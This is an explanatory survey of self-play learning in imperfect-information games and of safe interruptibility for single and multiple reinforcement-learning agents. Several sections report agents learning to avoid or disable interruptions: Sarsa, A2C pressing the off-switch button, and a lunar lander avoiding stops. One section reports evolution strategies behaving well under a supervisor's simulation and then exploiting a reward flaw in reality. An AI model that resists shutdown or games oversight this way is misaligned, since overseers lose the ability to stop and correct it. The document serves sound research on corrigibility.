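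*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) used this measure in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Players cannot see each other's private cards, which makes it an imperfect-information game. Good play generally requires randomness, because a player who bets only with strong cards reveals by betting that their hand is strong.

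Heinrich and Silver (2016) compared plain deep Q-learning with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which gives each agent two networks. One runs deep Q-learning on the agent's latest 200,000 experiences to find an approximate best response. The other approximates the agent's average strategy by imitating its past best responses, sampled at random from its whole history. The agent follows the average strategy in 90 per cent of games and the best response in the rest. Because an average over a long history changes slowly, each agent's stored experience stays nearly accurate about how its opponent plays.

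NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about the same as an exact version of fictitious play after 1,000 iterations. Heinrich and Silver tried 12 settings for plain deep Q-learning and kept the best, but its greedy strategy was still highly exploitable, as one would expect from a deterministic strategy in poker.

DQN's average strategy did not approach equilibrium either, although averages do converge in tabular fictitious play. Heinrich and Silver attributed this to nearly greedy play, which produces repetitive data from a narrow range of situations and so destabilises the networks. NFSP was also sensitive to design choices. Learning diverged when its second network imitated only recent behaviour, and progress stalled when agents played their best response half the time.

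Greedy play is less of a handicap in perfect-information games such as chess, where players take turns and see everything, so they have no need to randomise. In finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, repeatedly computing exact best responses leads to equilibrium. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) studies value-based learning in deterministic games of this kind. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that self-play combining search with a learned value function is supported by experiments, not by a convergence theorem.

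### The largest comparison

Later methods improved on NFSP. *DREAM* (2020), which minimises regret, needed about a hundredth as much experience as NFSP in Leduc. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues asked whether such specialised methods were necessary.

The researchers tested seven methods on five games with 6 to 27 million distinguishable situations per game, compared with 936 in Leduc. Four of the games were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, and the fifth was liar's dice. Three of the methods were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the strategy directly to raise its expected payoff. In this study, they also included a bonus for randomness. Two others, NFSP and PSRO, used Q-networks to find best responses. The researchers tried 50 settings for each method in each game and reran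 the best five with ten new random seeds. This took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

The three policy-gradient methods did best. NFSP matched or approached them in some games but usually did worse, and PSRO was mostly far behind. In phantom tic-tac-toe, one of the policy-gradient methods reached an estimated exploitability of about 0.14, where 1 means that a best responder always wins. Only about a tenth of PSRO's settings got below 0.79.

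All these methods remained far from exact equilibrium. A tabular solver given the full rules of phantom tic-tac-toe reached 0.0004 after 512 iterations. Exact fictitious play reached only 0.10 after the same number of iterations, so NFSP's difficulties may come partly from fictitious play itself.

The comparison is limited because four of the five games are similar, the researchers tested only one version of each specialised approach, and preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would keep improving with more training. Plain deep Q-learning was not one of the seven methods. The policy-gradient methods trained one network to play both sides, so they were not independent learners in the usual sense.

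### Why a temperature helps

The bonus for randomness plays the same role as the entropy term in the Q-learning dynamics. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), one of the three successful methods, each new strategy π maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_old)

Here q(a) is the value of action a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy ρ, usually uniform play, and the third limits how far the strategy moves in one step. With a uniform reference and no third term, the solution is softmax at temperature α. In tabular games, MMD converges to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

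Rudolph and colleagues found that policy-gradient methods did best with a randomness bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set the bonus between 0 and 0.01 by default. Earlier researchers may therefore have dismissed these methods because they tested them at too low a temperature. Low temperatures also make learning less stable in tabular games.

*GARIP* (2026) reports that MMD levels off at the smoothed equilibrium, as is usual with a fixed temperature. At default settings in Kuhn poker, a game even smaller than Leduc, MMD's exploitability was 0.54, compared with 0.076 for a method that pulls towards a running average.

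Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) show in *EMAgnet* that uniform play can be a poor reference because it pulls the learner towards every action, including useless ones. Lowering the pull over time does not fully solve this. The learner wastes time on bad actions while the pull is strong, and may settle on a nearly deterministic strategy once it is weak. *EMAgnet* instead pulls the strategy towards a network whose weights are a moving average of the learner's own. This network gradually drops bad actions but retains the various strategies the learner has recently cycled through.

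The table shows the average exploitability over 24 runs. In the navigation version of the card game Goofspiel, players must move across a grid to choose a card and forfeit if they do not reach one in time.

| Game | Uniform reference, two schedules for lowering the pull | Moving reference, current network | Moving reference, averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 and 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
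| Kuhn poker | 0.026 and 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 and 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Goofspiel with navigation | 0.683 and 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

The moving reference made no significant difference in rock-paper-scissors but helped most where nearly all sequences of moves were bad. The averaged network was often less exploitable than the current one. This only loosely resembles the tabular result that average play can approach equilibrium while current play circles it, because averaging two networks' weights is not the same as averaging their strategies.

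### Larger games

Self-play also produces very strong players in games too large for exact exploitability calculations. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used it to train one for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. According to Maidment and colleagues, Sokota's team gradually lowered the randomness bonus during training, much as Leonardos and colleagues proposed lowering the temperature.

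In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Here too, a network with averaged weights consistently played better than the latest network. The scores only measure strength against these opponents, and a specially trained challenger might still find weaknesses.

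Q-values can still help such systems by guiding a separately stored strategy. Policy-gradient methods usually estimate an action's value partly from what happens after it, which depends on the players' later random choices. These choices make the estimates noisy, and the noise does not fade with training because equilibrium strategies stay random. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise by using a Q-network to average over those choices. In three games with 23 to 52 million distinguishable situations, this lowered exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with four tuned policy-gradient methods. The Q-network uses both players' hidden information during training, which independent competitors could not do.

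### What theorists have proved

Chen and colleagues provide the closest guarantee for independent Q-learners with function approximation. In their algorithm, each player keeps one set of weights that learns Q-values quickly and a second set that slowly follows the first and determines the player's strategy. Target networks hold the estimates of future value fixed while the players learn. Each player sees only the state and its own actions and payoffs.

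Chen and colleagues prove that the players' current strategies approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum Markov games, with a polynomial bound on the amount of play needed. But the proof covers only linear function approximation, in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that play keeps visiting all states under every strategy the players can represent. If the method's second set of weights copies the first at every step, the method essentially becomes deep Q-learning with softmax choice and loses the slow change in strategy that the proof depends on.

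Deep versions of minimax-Q also have a gap between the algorithm and the convergence analysis. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) uses deep networks but analyses convergence only for linear approximation. Nash-DQN, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, computes an equilibrium from a network's joint Q-values in each state. It adapts a method that has a convergence proof for value tables.

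Regret-based methods lose part of their guarantee too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that the regret bound for one neural version includes a constant set by the network's approximation error, so more training does not shrink the bound to zero. For the policy-gradient methods behind the best recent results, Fan and Farina state that no general convergence theorem exists when the networks are nonlinear, as deep networks are.

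## When is a single Q-learner safely interruptible?

A human operator may need to stop a learning agent that is about to cause damage. The agent may then learn to avoid places where the operator steps in, or to disable the stop button. A single Q-learner in a fixed environment learns neither if it treats each interruption as a change in its own action and keeps trying every action. The proof reuses the single-agent convergence theorem, because interruptions change the agent's experience but not the values it converges to. The guarantee does not cover shutdowns that the agent records as the end of the task.

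### The robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, the operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward.

Suppose the robot needs one step to go outside and can then carry one box per step. Without interruptions, it earns close to 1 per step in the long run by working outside. If the operator stops it on half of its outdoor steps, an average trip takes three steps and brings in one box, or 1/3 per step. A robot that learns from this experience stays inside and sorts boxes for 0.6 per step, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

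Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's data introduces a different bias, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a counterexample. A simpler example has the same problem. Suppose route A leads equally often to a reward of 1 and to a dangerous spot worth 0, while route B always earns 0.6. Route B is better, since A averages 0.5. But if the operator always interrupts at the dangerous spot and deletes those episodes, every remaining episode on route A earned 1. The robot then switches to A and runs into danger half the time. Even if the operator interrupts on only 90 per cent of visits to the dangerous spot, A appears to be worth 0.91.

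### Interruptions as changes of behaviour

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in how the agent behaves. Their model has three parts:

- The initiation function I(s) gives the probability that state s calls for an interruption, for example because the operator sends a signal or a sensor detects a cliff edge.
- The number θ is the probability that such a call takes effect.
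- The interruption policy π_INT chooses the agent's actions during an interruption, for example by making it step back from the edge.

If π is the agent's own policy, called the base policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

θ is the probability that the button works once someone has pressed it, not the probability that someone presses it. The designer sets θ as part of the agent.

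The interruption policy would drive the warehouse robot indoors. The robot then records that it went inside and updates its Q-value for going inside. Its Q-value for carrying a box changes only when it actually carries one. If it instead recorded an attempt to carry a box that ended indoors with no reward, the Q-value for carrying would fall, and the original problem would return.

### The definition

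A base policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 lets the agent learn to act optimally for the task without interruptions. At each step, the test compares what the base policy would earn from the interrupted agent's current situation, if no further interruption occurred, with the most that any policy could earn from there. The strong version of the definition requires the difference to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time go to zero.

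An agent that already has the optimal policy meets this definition, so a designer could train it without interruptions and add the button afterwards. The definition matters for agents that keep learning while people supervise them.

In 2016 MIRI, a research institute Armstrong was affiliated with, described interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. A corrigible agent helps its operators correct or replace it. Safe interruptibility is a weaker requirement, since the agent only has to be indifferent to being interrupted.

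### When avoiding interruptions pays

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that an agent that maximises its reward with interruptions included is not safely interruptible. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, a earns 1 and b earns 0. Interruptions occur only in state 2, where they force the agent to take b.

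Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a and earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the same policy starting in state 1 still earns 1 at the first step. At the second step it earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Later rewards cannot exceed 1 each, so they add at most 0.5 after discounting. The total is at most 1.75, and further interruptions lower it.

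An agent that always takes b in state 1 earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. This policy avoids every interruption by never entering state 2, so it is the better policy for an agent that takes interruptions into account. But it earns 0.2 less than the agent could earn if interruptions stopped. This shortfall never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

### Why Q-learning is safely interruptible

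Given the state and action, the average of a Q-learner's target, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), depends only on the environment and the current table. It is the same whether the action was greedy, random or imposed by the interruption policy. The Bellman operator therefore contains neither θ nor the interruption policy, and the contraction proof leads to the same Q⋆ as before.

In the two-state example, the optimal values in state 1 are 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b. Interruptions in state 2 give the agent more samples of b there, but they don't lower its estimate of a. The agent still prefers a in state 1 and keeps entering state 2, where the operator interrupts it.

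Interruptions can still break one condition of the theorem, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If the button always works and always forces b in state 2, the agent never learns what a does there. This is why θ must start below 1. Orseau and Armstrong require the base policy to become greedy in the limit while the agent, interruptions included, keeps trying everything. They show that an epsilon-greedy agent achieves this with

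ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where n is the number of visits to the state, and c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. The agent follows its own policy with probability at least c′/√n, and then explores with probability c/√n. With m actions, each one therefore has a probability of at least cc′/(mn). These probabilities add up to infinity over all visits, which guarantees infinitely many tries. Without interruptions, ε could fall as fast as c/n. Combined with this θ, that schedule would give a bound proportional to 1/n^1.5, whose sum is finite, so exploration might stop too early.

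The guarantee makes interruption less reliable. Suppose c and c′ are both 1, and the operator presses the button every time the agent visits a certain state. The button fails about 2,000 times in the first million visits, including the very first. If there are two actions, the agent tries each through exploration only about seven times in those visits. Reducing c′ to 0.01 cuts the failures to about 20, but it also cuts exploration by a factor of 100.

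Orseau and Armstrong's alternative schedule sets ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the total number of steps. With c′ = 1, after a million steps the button still fails about 7 per cent of the time. They leave open whether the learner would still converge if θ rose faster.

The remaining assumptions are those of the ordinary theorem, plus the requirement that the agent can reach any state from any other.

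### Why Sarsa fails, and how to repair it

Sarsa's target depends on a′, the action the agent takes next. During an interruption, a′ comes from the interruption policy, so Sarsa learns the value of being interrupted. In the two-state example, as θ approaches 1, the agent expects to earn 0 on reaching state 2 and at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 from then on. Taking a in state 1 is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, compared with at least 1.8 for b, so Sarsa learns to choose b and avoid the operator.

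Sarsa's values still converge under interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that its update remains a contraction, apart from an error that fades with exploration. But the values it converges to depend on the interruptions, so convergence alone does not make a learner safely interruptible.

Safe Sarsa makes Sarsa safely interruptible by changing only the next action used in the update, a′. The agent still carries out the interruption policy's action, but it draws a′ from its own base policy. The interruptions then no longer affect the fixed point, and as exploration fades, Safe Sarsa converges to the same optimal values as Q-learning.

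Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weak version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this agent as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. No computer could run it, so the result shows only that great learning ability and safe interruptibility are compatible in principle.

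### Any change to an agent's actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the model beyond interruptions. In its modified-action Markov decision process, a function P_A(a | π, s) gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can represent an operator's override, a ban on certain actions or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects what an agent would do in other states before letting it act.

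Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values of the unmodified task under any function that modifies the agent's actions, if the agent still takes every action in every state infinitely often. Epsilon-greedy exploration does not ensure this, because the modification may block an action completely.

Langlois and Everitt show that an algorithm's response to modifications depends on whether the objective it solves contains P_A. Earlier researchers had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to off-policy and on-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa, Langlois and Everitt's generalisation of Safe Sarsa, is on-policy and ignores modifications just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action carried out, takes future modifications into account but not the one affecting its current choice. Its equations may have no solution, in which case the convergence result does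 not apply. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest reward, take every modification into account. This partly answers a question Orseau and Armstrong left open about methods that search directly for a policy: unless the algorithm is changed, such methods have an incentive to work around interruptions.

In one experiment, an agent chooses whether to act in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete a task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, with a penalty of 3. The table shows the policies that each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs.

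| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Reward from chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are still preferable because their behaviour makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. Ignoring interruptions therefore helps with oversight, but it doesn't teach an agent what its operator wants.

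### The off-switch gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether deep reinforcement learning agents avoid interruptions. An agent must cross a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. The direct route passes over a tile that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends at step 100. A route four steps longer passes over a button that disables the tile.

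The direct route takes 8 steps, so it earns 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −29. Pressing the button first always earns 38. An agent that maximises its actual reward should therefore press the button, while a safely interruptible one should take the direct route.

A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an advanced form of deep Q-learning, went straight to the goal. These results match the tabular theory, but Rainbow's result depended on two implementation details. In the published code, DeepMind's *AI safety gridworlds*, an interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with "up", which runs it into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow so that it updated the value of "up" rather than of the action it had proposed. They also switched off a standard feature that sums rewards over several steps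 before each update, because summing them makes learning partly on-policy.

Ignoring modifications can also be harmful. In another gridworld, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 can drink whisky for a reward of 5. If it does, it then moves at random 90 per cent of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values each state as if the agent could act perfectly from then on. With a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the whisky.

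Langlois and Everitt found the same trade-off in the off-switch gridworld and a simplified whisky gridworld. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. A designer can get both right with Q-learning by choosing which action the agent records. For interruptions, it should record the action carried out. For the whisky, it should record the action it intended, so that the random movement the whisky causes counts as part of the environment. This works only if the modification of the action depends only on the state and the agent's action probabilities there.

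### Shutdowns that end the episode

The theorem assumes that the agent's experience continues after an interruption. When an episode ends, a Q-learner normally updates towards r alone, which treats all future value as 0. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9, so its correct value is 9. If the operator shuts the agent down after half of these actions, the learned value is 4.5, and the agent has a reason to avoid the shutdown. If the next state were worth −10, shutdowns would raise the action's learned value from −9 to −4.5, and the agent would have a reason to seek them. Leike and colleagues note that a shutdown worth 0 leaves the agent indifferent only if it expects exactly 0 from continuing.

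In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) observed this effect in a simulated lunar lander. They started from a partly trained policy and attached no reward or penalty to emergency stops, so further training should have left the policy unchanged. But the learner treated each stop as the end of the task, and it learned to avoid stops so strongly that it rarely landed successfully.

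Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to end the episode at a stop but still include the estimated value of the next state, γV(s′), in the update. In the example above, the action's value would then stay at 9. They generally want their agents to learn from interventions, and penalise stops for that purpose, but the same update would help an agent that should ignore interventions. However, this update cannot replace the experience lost after each stop. If every visit to a state ends in a shutdown, the agent never learns what lies beyond that state, and the exploration condition fails.

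### Memory and changing environments

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent eventually learns, so it does not guarantee good behaviour immediately after the operator hands back control. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones that rely on memory because they cannot observe all the surrounding traffic. During an override, a drone's memory fills with observations from manoeuvres it did not choose, and its risk of collision rises after it regains control. The best design cut these collisions by 74 per cent by signalling to the network when an override had occurred and processing that signal separately. The drones did not use Q-learning, but a Q-learner with memory could have the same problem.

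The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, even though Orseau and Armstrong motivate their definition with agents that keep adapting to a changing world. Their schedules make adaptation ever slower. With c and c′ equal to 1 and two actions, an agent that has visited a constantly interrupted state a million times tries a given action there through exploration about once in two million visits. If the rewards then change, the agent may not find out for a very long time. Other learning agents change the environment continually, and interrupting one of them changes what the rest experience.

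## Why does safe interruptibility fail for several independent learners, and what restores it?

A single Q-learner can ignore interruptions because they change only its own actions, which it records. When several independent learners share an environment, interrupting one also changes the rewards of the others. The others cannot observe the interruption, so their value estimates come to include its effects. The known remedy is to notify all agents whenever an operator interrupts any of them and have them all discard those steps. With many agents, this can discard nearly all the data. It also protects only the individual updates from the effects of interruptions, so whether learning converges, and to which equilibrium, still depends on the game and the learning rule.

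### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the problem with two self-driving cars. Adam's car is in front, and Bob's car cannot overtake it. Each car gets a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the car ahead. Without interruptions, both learn to drive fast and stay far apart.

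Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob never interrupts his own car. Bob's car can therefore avoid the slowdowns by tailgating, and the penalty for tailgating is smaller than the benefit. Once Bob's car has learned this, Adam no longer dares to brake, even when snow makes the road dangerous.

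Giving each car a safely interruptible single-agent algorithm would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions, not its own. Langlois and Everitt's result on modified actions does not help either, because their model keeps the environment's rewards and transition probabilities fixed. Adam's braking changes the traffic around Bob's car, which is part of that car's environment.

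Adam could also be malicious and brake in a pattern that teaches Bob's car a dangerous habit. El Mhamdi and colleagues want their definition to cover malicious operators as well as cautious ones.

### A definition that does not mention the optimum

The single-agent definition requires an interrupted agent to learn the policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so no policy is optimal on its own. Requiring a Nash equilibrium instead would not help, because competing learners may fail to reach one even without interruptions. Two greedy Q-learners in matching pennies cycle forever, so we cannot tell from their final policies whether interruptions did any harm.

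El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask only that interruptions leave each step of learning unchanged. As in the single-agent model, θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect once an operator calls for it. Each agent has its own operator, who can interrupt it independently of the others. A system of learners has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold, whenever the operators interrupt and whatever behaviour they impose:

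1. Some sequence of θ rising to 1 still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given all the agents' current Q-tables, the state and the action taken, the probability distribution of an agent's next Q-table does not depend on θ.

In the second condition, "the action taken" means the joint action for a joint-action learner but only the agent's own action for an independent learner, which is why their results differ.

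The second condition allows the other agents' tables to keep changing, and the correct values to change with them, as long as interruptions add no further change. The environment can therefore remain non-stationary. The condition also prevents the Q-tables from settling at values that would be impossible without interruptions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if its update formula does not use θ and the experience it learns from does not depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the Q-tables. Q-learning is neutral because it learns from a reward and a next state, whose probabilities depend only on the state and the joint action. Safe Sarsa is also neutral, but Sarsa is not, because its experience includes the next action, which may be forced.

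### Exploring despite several operators

The first condition is harder to meet with more agents. In the worst case, the operators press every button at every step. Trying a particular joint action may then require all m agents to escape interruption and explore at the same time. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose

ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m)

where n is the number of visits to the state, and c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. Their proof gives each joint action a probability of at least a constant times 1/n, and these probabilities add up to infinity. However, multiplying m factors of ε by m factors of 1 − θ actually gives a constant times 1/n². That sum is finite, so the agents might try some joint actions only finitely often. Replacing 1/m with 1/(2m) in both formulas gives the required 1/n, and for one agent it reproduces the schedule of Orseau and Armstrong. The paper's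 alternative schedule, which uses c/log t and 1 − c′/log t at step t, does not have this problem.

With the corrected exponent, the buttons stay unreliable for a very long time. With ten agents and both constants equal to 1, each button still fails about half the time after a million visits to a state. Lowering c′ to 0.01 cuts the failure rate to about 0.5 per cent, but it makes the guaranteed rate of joint exploration 10²⁰ times smaller. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that real operators would not try to interrupt every agent at every step, so faster schedules may work in practice.

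### Learners that see every action

Joint-action learners with a neutral rule satisfy the definition if their exploration schedule is suitable. In matching pennies, player 1 loses 1 when it shows Heads against Tails, whether player 2 chose Tails or an operator imposed it. Interruptions affect how often player 1 updates its value for that pair of actions, but not what it learns from each update.

This protects the Q-tables but not necessarily the strategies that agents derive from them. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, for example, predict what a partner will do from its past actions. If an operator forces player 2 to show Heads in 80 per cent of rounds, and player 2 mixes evenly in the rest, player 2 shows Heads 90 per cent of the time. A player 1 that used such predictions would then always show Heads, even though every entry in its joint table was correct.

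El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest extending the second condition to everything that influences an agent's choice of action. In the conference version, they recommend choosing actions by minimax, because a minimax strategy does not depend on how the other agents behave. They add that minimax-Q and Nash-Q require each agent to know the others' Q-tables. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can work out its opponent's table by reversing the signs in its own.

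### Why independent learners fail

El Mhamdi and colleagues give a counterexample to safe interruptibility for independent Q-learners, with a single state and a discount factor of 0. Two agents each choose action 0 or action 1. Both earn a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The operators press both agents' interruption buttons at every step, and an interruption forces agent 1 to play 0 and agent 2 to play 1.

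Suppose agent 2's Q-values currently favour action 1. When agent 1 plays 0, it earns a reward only if agent 2 also plays 0. For that to happen, agent 2 must escape interruption, which has probability 1 − θ. It must then explore, which has probability ε, and happen to pick 0, which has probability one half. Agent 1's chance of a reward is therefore

(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, this is 10 per cent without interruptions but 1 per cent when θ is 0.9. The distribution of agent 1's next Q-value depends on θ, so the second condition fails even though Q-learning is a neutral rule.

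In this example, the harm can outlast the interruptions. As θ approaches 1, agent 1 almost always faces action 1 and learns to prefer it, while agent 2 almost always faces action 0 and learns to prefer that. If the operators then stop interrupting, the agents start out mismatched and earn a reward only when one of them explores. Without interruptions, Claus and Boutilier's learners eventually coordinate in a game of this form. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that interruptions can destroy even this weak convergence. Their proof shows only that a single update depends on θ, but the mismatch in this example supports their stronger conclusion.

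The counterexample is a coordination game, in which the agents have the same interests. The argument also applies to competitive games, because it relies only on one agent's reward depending on another's action.

### An interrupted opponent in matching pennies

Matching pennies illustrates the competitive case. An operator again forces player 2 to show Heads in 80 per cent of rounds, and player 2 chooses Heads or Tails with equal probability in the rest. Player 1 is now an independent learner, so it sees only the side it shows and its payoff. The table shows the values it learns with a discount factor of 0.

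| Rounds player 1 learns from | How often player 2 shows Heads in them | Player 1's value for Heads | Player 1's value for Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds, with no interruptions | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All rounds, with interruptions | 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Only the rounds without an interruption | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's values in the second row are correct for the opponent it faces but wrong for the game without interruptions. They would lead a greedy player 1 to show Heads every time. Once the interruptions stopped, an opponent that noticed this could win every round until player 1 relearned its values.

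Player 2's strategy is fixed in this example, but a learning player 2 might adapt to its own interruptions. Suppose the operator forced Heads in only 40 per cent of rounds. Player 2 could still show Heads half the time overall by showing it in one sixth of its free rounds. Player 1's values would then both be 0, as they should be. But if the interruptions stopped and player 2 kept its strategy, player 1 could win an average of 2/3 per round by always showing Tails.

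### Discarding the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues restore safe interruptibility by giving every agent a signal at the end of each step that shows whether any agent was interrupted. The agents receive it before they update their Q-values, and if any agent was interrupted, they all discard the step. The signal covers only interruptions that took effect, so the agents keep a step if an operator pressed a button but it failed.

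With this change, independent learners that use a neutral rule and a suitable exploration schedule satisfy both conditions. In the car example, Bob's car discards every step in which Adam takes over and brakes. In the remaining steps, keeping its distance never leads Adam to brake, so tailgating brings the penalty with no benefit to offset it.

Discarding data can easily bias learning, but here an agent's rewards and next states after a given action have the same distribution as they would without interruptions. Whether an interruption happens depends on the situation before anyone acts, so given the state and the joint action, the reward and next state do not depend on whether there was an interruption. In the steps that remain, all the other agents followed their own policies.

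Deleting whole interrupted episodes, as in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, causes a bias because the deletion depends on where the agent's action led. With the repair for independent learners, the agent would instead keep the step that took it into a dangerous state and discard only the forced step that followed.

The repair would fail if operators decided whether to interrupt an agent based on the action it was about to take. Suppose an operator overrode player 2 in matching pennies whenever it was about to show Tails. Player 2 would have chosen Heads in every uninterrupted round, and player 1 would learn values of 1 and −1 for its two actions. Safety filters that block particular actions work this way, so the proof does not cover them.

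### How much data is left?

The agents keep a step only if no agent was interrupted, so the share of steps they keep shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. The table assumes that operators interrupt each agent independently at the same rate.

| Number of agents | Each interrupted in 1% of steps | Each interrupted in 10% of steps | Each interrupted in 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% kept | 81% kept | 25% kept |
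| 10 | 90% kept | 35% kept | 0.1% kept |
| 100 | 37% kept | 0.003% kept | Practically none kept |

Ten agents that are each interrupted half the time therefore need about 1,000 times as much experience as they would without interruptions. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (Brouet, 2017), an article from the researchers' institution, EPFL, quotes co-author Alexandre Maurer as saying that the method works regardless of the number of robots. This is true of the theorem, which concerns infinite experience, but not of learning in a practical amount of time.

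In the public NIPS 2017 reviews of *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, one reviewer called the rule for discarding steps "overly strong". The reasoning behind the rule does appear to allow agents to keep more data. An agent's own interruption does no harm, because Q-learning records the action the agent was forced to take. The agent could therefore keep steps in which no other agent was interrupted. In a repeated network game, where an agent's payoffs depend only on its neighbours, it could also ignore interruptions of more distant agents. With two neighbours that are each interrupted half the time, it could keep a quarter of all rounds, however large the network.

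The signal may also be hard to provide. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider it realistic because the environment already sends each agent its reward and the new state. Another NIPS reviewer objected that cars of different makes might not share information. In the conference version, El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that do not communicate at all, and that cars would need common rules for communicating. Competing firms may be even less willing to cooperate, because each would have to tell its rivals whenever it overrode its own software. A malicious operator who could suppress the signal would defeat the repair.

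Nobody has shown how well the method works in practice, since the paper contains no experiments and its proofs cover only Q-tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the definition also suits neural networks, because it does not require a proof of convergence. However, they warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into, and suggest a replay memory that favours experience from long after the last interruption.

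### What the definition does not protect

Two single-agent examples show that neither the new property nor the original one implies the other. An agent that explores but never changes its Q-table satisfies both new conditions, because an update that does nothing cannot depend on θ. But it never learns to act well, so it is not safely interruptible in the original sense. A Q-learner that halves its step sizes whenever θ is above one half would still have the original property, because its values would converge to the optimum. It would lack the new property because its updates would depend on θ.

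Dynamic safe interruptibility does not guarantee that learning succeeds. Two greedy Q-learners playing matching pennies can satisfy it and still cycle forever, just as they would without interruptions.

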